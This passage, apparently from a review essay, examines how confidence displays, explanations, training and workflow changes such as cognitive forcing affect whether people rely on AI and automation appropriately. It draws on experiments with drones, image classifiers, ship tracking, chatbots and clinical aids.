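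Participants either transcribed each of 60 images of distorted letters and digits themselves or left it to an AI that was right about half the time. When the AI's confidence appeared on randomly chosen images, people who saw fewer of these cues made worse choices about when to use the AI. When Pred-RC picked the images, people chose about as well with few cues as with many. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two methods at random. They had collected the data on random cues earlier, from other participants.

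Pred-RC works only if it predicts people correctly. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. Pred-RC still predicted a 96% chance that this participant would use the AI on a later image, with or without the cue. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the image's blue background caused the error, because the AI was good at such images and people tended to notice this.

Pred-RC's target is also questionable. It tries to match the probability that a person uses the AI to the probability that the AI succeeds, regardless of how well the person would do alone. People in this experiment transcribed 84% of images correctly on their own. If the AI has a 70% chance of transcribing an image correctly, they should normally do it by hand, but Pred-RC would aim for them to use the AI 70% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method leaves out the person's ability.

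A selective display also needs a good estimate of how likely the machine is to fail. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier, both right 80% of the time. In one version, the confidence score was the probability that the classifier gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. In the other, the score came from a second neural network trained on examples of the classifier's right and wrong labels. If the score was low, the screen showed a request for help. Before seeing the classifier's label, participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves.

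In the first round, eight people labelled 50 images with each version. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the average counts.

| Measure | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that people let through, out of 10 | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct labels that people overrode, out of 40 | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| d′ | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.3 | −0.3 |

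People became much better at choosing when to step in, while their overall willingness to accept the classifier's labels stayed the same. This means their resolution improved, which the drone experiments couldn't establish. A second round with eight more people gave similar results. However, all 16 were engineers and scientists at the company where the researchers work, and the images showed things anyone can recognise, like cats and ships. A request for help is less useful when the person finds the same cases hard as the classifier does.

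Participants also rated their trust in the trained version 34% higher than in the other version in the first round, and 52% higher in the second. Both versions were equally accurate, so the higher ratings alone aren't evidence of better calibration. Participants may have been rating how useful the requests were.

### Percentages, odds and explanations

Even a valid cue helps only if people combine it properly with their own judgement. Suppose a woman looks at a cloud of dots and thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that most are blue, while an aid puts the odds at 39 to 1 that most are orange. If their errors are unrelated and both colours were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are 39 ÷ 4, or about 10 to 1 in favour of orange (a 91% chance).

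People usually fall short of this ideal, and Bartlett and McCarley tested whether changing how an aid expresses its certainty would help. In their experiments, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, people judged whether a display had more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that gave its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Odds of 39:1 are equivalent to 97.5% confidence, so the difficulty is probably in weighing the aid's evidence against one's own rather than in reading the number.

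Richer kinds of support have had mixed results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students ten difficult visual pattern-completion puzzles. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer, or the AI's probability for each option. Accuracy across these four groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%. None of the additions significantly improved accuracy over the answer alone, though with 20 students in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

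An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a separate experiment, 27 students solved similar puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation or heatmap. Their confidence rose only at this last stage.

Students could have made better use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to the same students' answers that accepted the AI's answer if its top option's probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (95% instead of 76%), as the rule corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than the students had.

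Explanations did help with verbal logic. Another 80 students answered ten questions from a US law school admission test. They were shown ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. Showing its stated probabilities didn't help (47.0%), perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Students who saw explanations written by experts got only 55.5% right.

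The results may have differed between the tasks because students could compare a written argument directly with a written question, but had to translate the argument into shapes to check it against a visual puzzle. The experiments also used different models and different kinds of explanation, so we can't tell from them whether this is the reason. Even with ChatGPT-5's explanations, students corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

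Other experiments also suggest that people benefit from information they can check. In the quiz tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that an AI's displayed confidence did little to predict whether players switched to its answer, while explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students did better when the aid showed its reasoning (d′ of 2.15 against 1.81), mainly because they accepted more good advice. They rejected almost the same share of bad advice either way (73% against 72%).

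Confidence scores can help in some settings. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that after people began to see an AI's confidence, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

### When the machine's confidence is misleading

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that described the problem, some had one that told them what to do, and some had neither. Accurate displays helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate ones made them perform worse than pilots with no display, especially when they gave commands.

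An adviser can also mislead people when its answers are as good as usual but its confidence is uninformative. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people and analysed the results of the 80 who met their standards for accuracy and attention. In each trial, participants steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which responded with less delay. They then saw an AI's choice and its confidence on a four-point scale, and could change their answers.

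The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. For 42 participants, its confidence was usually higher when it was right, while for the other 38, its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues call these versions well calibrated and poorly calibrated, but the difference is in resolution.

With the informative version, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one almost four times as often as from right to wrong (42.5% against 11.0%). With the uninformative version, both changes were nearly equally common (28.4% against 25.6%), so people gained little from changing their minds.

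The researchers also calculated how accurate the team would be if it always used the more confident partner's answer. Accuracy was 75.0% with the informative version and 70.5% with the uninformative one. They report that, with the uninformative version, this rule did significantly worse than the better partner alone, but their test statistic (t = 1.15) is too small to be significant. The changes of mind are therefore stronger evidence of harm than this comparison.

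People can learn to correct for confidence scores that are consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in each of 50 answers. People judged whether each answer was right and immediately found out. The AI was right half the time. People's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the AI's scores were too high, and from 62% to 88% when they were too low.

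Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w·ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the chance of success that the person infers from it, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Both b and w change with feedback. For example, someone who has learned to discount an overconfident AI might have b = −1 and w = 1, and would then treat a stated 90% as 77% and a stated 60% as 36%.

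Another group saw confidence scores that were high when the AI was likely to be wrong and low when it was likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned to use the scores. An AI that is only overconfident is a small problem by comparison, provided people get feedback. No correction can help if the scores are unrelated to the AI's errors, as they nearly were for some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants. For designers, a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones therefore matters more than the exactness of its percentages.

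### Choosing between training and a display

A machine's confidence score can reflect only the information it has. Conflict-detection software may still show high confidence in its prediction if it has no record of a pilot's request to fly around a storm, so controllers need training to recognise the request as a cue that the prediction may be wrong. Such training matters more if people check less when confidence is high, as the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study seem to have done.

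A display is the better choice when people can't otherwise see the cue, such as the age of the machine's data, or when the machine has too many weak points for people to remember. It may also suit software that changes often, because developers can update the confidence score along with the model. They would still have to test the new score against a record of the machine's right and wrong answers. If its low-confidence answers are nearly as accurate as the rest, the display will do little to improve people's decisions.

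People may also need training to use the display itself. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes a tool that showed people the probability of meeting dangerous weather on a flight path. A highly accurate version reduced the squared error of their own probability estimates by 41% compared with no tool, while a version closer in accuracy to current forecasts reduced it by only 7%. But people's estimates remained much less well calibrated than the tool's, and the researchers recommend training people to use such displays. Li and Steyvers' participants needed only 50 trials, but they found out immediately whether each answer was right, and that feedback is easier to provide in training than on the job.

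## Whether better judgments lead to better reliance and team results

Training and displays can both improve how people judge a machine. The fourth premise of the case for emphasis also requires that people act on these improved judgements and that doing so improves the team's results.

### Judging difficulty without using it

Vangsness and Young (2017), in *The role of difficulty in dynamic risk mitigation decisions*, used a video game to study the step from judgement to action. Seventy-nine students spent 40 minutes shooting stuffed-animal zombies. The difficulty of each level was random and depended on how fast the zombies moved, how often they appeared or how many shots players could take. Every two minutes, players said whether the game had become easier or harder. Every five minutes, they chose between a shield, which blocked attacks but needed good timing, and a health pack, which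 repaired damage afterwards.

Players judged difficulty accurately, but it was recent damage, not these judgements, that helped predict which tool they chose. As the session went on, players who had taken heavy damage increasingly chose the shield, and those who had taken little chose the health pack. They seemed to be reacting to past losses rather than using difficulty to anticipate new ones.

In a second experiment with 88 students, half had a shield that stayed on until it had blocked five attacks. These players came to strongly prefer the shield, regardless of how much damage they had taken. Participants again judged difficulty accurately, but their judgements still didn't help predict the choice.

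This is weaker evidence against the fourth premise than it looks. Both tools cancelled the same amount of damage per use, so a player who judged difficulty perfectly had no obvious reason to prefer one. Players also weren't deciding whether to rely on a teammate. But the results suggest that a trainer who teaches people to recognise hard cases should also teach them what to do about them. Vangsness and Young similarly suggest that training might get people to use cues from the task when they choose how to protect themselves.

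### Trust, self-confidence and the decision to switch automation on

People who trust a machine more don't necessarily use it much more. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance in earlier studies, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.43 between following an AI's advice and self-rated reliance on it, but self-rated reliance is closer to behaviour than trust is.

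These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether the same person relies more on the answers she trusts more, which is what emphasis is supposed to achieve. Patton also found that when researchers made a machine more reliable, trust and reliance generally rose together.

Patton then ran three experiments in which people could turn automation on or leave it off. In the first, 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. They could turn on an alert for full trucks, which was right 13 times out of 15. Making the codes harder to tell apart lowered accuracy on both tasks but had no detectable effect on use of the alert, which stayed between 55% and 60%. The students' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand also hardly changed, even though they did it less accurately.

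In the second experiment, 50 people steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of 5 to 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%. People turned it on more often with 20 ships than with five (63% against 52%, p = 0.03), though the overall difference across the four ship counts wasn't significant. Those who did worst alone were no more likely to use the aid (r = 0.007), and people whose accuracy it improved most used it only slightly more, if at all (r = 0.20, p = 0.06).

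The third experiment used the same task with 86 people. Patton tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed by first showing some people two ships and others 28, but both groups found 15 ships about equally hard. The experiment therefore can't show whether making a task seem harder changes reliance, though it does show how use of the automation changed with actual difficulty.

| Measure | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
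|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (out of 5) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Trust in the aid minus self-confidence | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

When Patton analysed these factors together, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use of the aid, but perceived difficulty, perceived workload and trust did not. Perceived difficulty also added nothing to the prediction in the video game.

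### Why the gap may matter more than trust

Okamura and Yamada's method assumes that people decide whether to use a machine by comparing its chance of success with their own. On that assumption, emphasising difficulty changes a person's choice only if she learns that it affects her and the machine differently. Suppose a woman expects an aid to be right on 88% of cases and herself on 75%. A trainer warns her that one kind of case is hard, and she lowers both figures by 15 points for those cases. Both beliefs may now be more accurate, but the gap between them is still 13 points, so she uses the aid as before.

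In Patton's third experiment, the gap between trust in the aid and self-confidence changed mainly because self-confidence fell, from an average of 3.3 with two ships to 2.2 with 28. Trust rose only from 3.2 to 3.5. Across all trials, use of the aid correlated more strongly with the gap (0.32) and with self-confidence (−0.28) than with trust (0.12). Students in Liang and colleagues' study likewise asked for more help after practice had shown them how badly they did alone.

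When people compare a machine's ability with their own, better information about the machine doesn't correct any misjudgment of themselves. In Patton's experiment, people's self-confidence correlated only 0.34 with their accuracy without the aid. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

The gap still predicts use only weakly, explaining about a tenth of the variation, and is barely better than self-confidence alone. Patton asked about trust and confidence after people had chosen whether to use the aid, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice. Patton also cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which trust, rather than self-confidence, affected reliance on an aid that was always on.

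### More trust, the same reliance

An explanation can raise trust without changing what people do. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people did a similar ship task with an aid that highlighted the most suspicious of six ships and was right 87% of the time. Half also saw the reason for each highlight, such as how many times a ship had copied their moves. People who saw reasons trusted the aid more (5.49 against 5.03 out of 7, p = 0.03), but they followed it about as often (88% against 86%) and were no more accurate.

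Overall, people agreed with the aid on 87% of trials, exactly matching its reliability. They accepted 71% of its wrong choices, which implies they accepted about 89% of its right ones and gives a d′ of only about 0.7. A researcher who compared only the averages would mistake this for ideal reliance.

The team correctly identified both the ship and its behaviour on 75% of trials. When people chose the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. The highlighted ship was the right one on 87% of trials, so someone who always chose it could have expected to get both right on about 81% of trials (0.87 × 0.93).

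In medicine, too, a team can do worse than the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study of melanoma diagnosis and found that clinicians with AI support did about eight points better than clinicians alone but two points worse than the AI alone. When clinicians also saw explanations, they did about three points worse than the AI. A hospital that compared the team only with unaided clinicians would not see this difference.

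### Using AI for simple tasks

People may also rely on a machine when they have little to gain from it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of US adults (2,691 in total, counting some people twice), with tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. In one study, 498 people could ask a chatbot for help and did so on 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group had predicted that they would use AI on 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

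The researchers then compared how long 600 people expected the tasks to take with how long 1,001 people took. They randomly assigned the people in the second group, 307 of whom were also in the first, to work alone or with AI.

| Average time per task | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

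The actual time saving wasn't statistically significant, and on the easier tasks people took ten seconds longer with AI. They predicted their own speed well but overlooked much of the time it takes to write a prompt and read the reply. A user who knows exactly how accurate a chatbot is could still underestimate how long it takes to use.

Experience didn't correct it in the third study, in which 592 people began with two tasks alone, two tasks with AI or no tasks. People who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The difference in use could be inertia, since the researchers measured later use immediately after the first tasks.

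*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng et al., 2026) found the same pattern with 1,237 people. Participants accurately predicted how long tasks would take them without AI, but underestimated how long they would take with it by almost a minute. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made the work feel easier by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. People who would rather spend a little longer than think harder may therefore have a good reason to use AI, even if they misjudge the time.

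Both papers compare average predictions with average behaviour, so they can't show how wrong any individual was. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and appeared beside the answer box. Some people used it only to check an answer or out of curiosity.

### Effort, time, stakes and accountability

The trouble of using a tool can outweigh its benefits. Vangsness and Young describe an aid for air traffic controllers and tactical coordinators that people rarely used, partly because it distracted them from watching the airspace. Making a good aid easier to access may therefore improve reliance more than further training on when it works.

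Time pressure can make knowledge about a machine more useful, as it did for Woroch and colleagues' busy participants. But it can also leave people no time to check or replace an answer they suspect is wrong, in which case they gain nothing from the suspicion.

Higher stakes can make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which an AI's advice was wrong. When they rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. Because the advice was wrong, this result can't show whether people became more selective or just more suspicious. Greater caution can look like better judgement, as Masalonis's trained controllers illustrate.

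Accountability may have a similar effect. Vangsness and Young cite research in which people who had to justify their choices took fewer risks, even when they had ways to reduce the danger. A worker might accept an answer she doubts if she expects to be blamed for overriding the machine, or check answers she has good reason to trust if she expects to be blamed for following it.

### Why accurate judgement is still necessary

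None of these influences helps a person identify which answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The observer in the running example does better if she overrides the aid on unusual cases, but worse if she overrides it just as often at random. Incentives and deadlines can change how often she overrides the aid, but she needs accurate judgement to choose the right cases.

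The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from people who could act on what they learned. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could change their response to ice during the approach, and those who saw the aid's confidence had fewer stalls. Johnson and colleagues' crews did not have that option because nobody else could fly the drone. A trainer should therefore find out what people can do about a doubtful answer before teaching them to spot one.

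### Changing the workflow instead

Designers can also change the order in which people work. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion: giving their own answer first, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicking to see it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

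| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the table, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from cases where it was wrong. On these figures, people became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) and less willing to accept either (c moved from −0.5 to −0.2).

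Participants tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the stricter measure, choosing both ingredients correctly when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance.

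Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 adults practised checking health claims, with some seeing an AI's answer first and others seeing the evidence first. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence first were no better at judging new claims without an AI answer, and the estimate slightly favoured the other group (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.052). The AI was always right during the practice session, so the study tested what people learned about checking claims, not whether they could resist bad advice.

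A workflow change has a clear advantage over emphasis because nobody needs to know where the machine is weak. But people spend extra time on every case, including the many that the machine gets right. If an observer spent 30 seconds on her own answer before seeing the aid's, 1,000 cases would take more than eight extra hours. Doing this only for the 200 unusual cases would take 100 minutes and still cover two-thirds of the aid's errors, but she or the software would need a valid cue to identify those cases.

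Software can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong, so that people have to decide for themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from following wrong ones, but clinicians also left more patients who needed treatment untreated.
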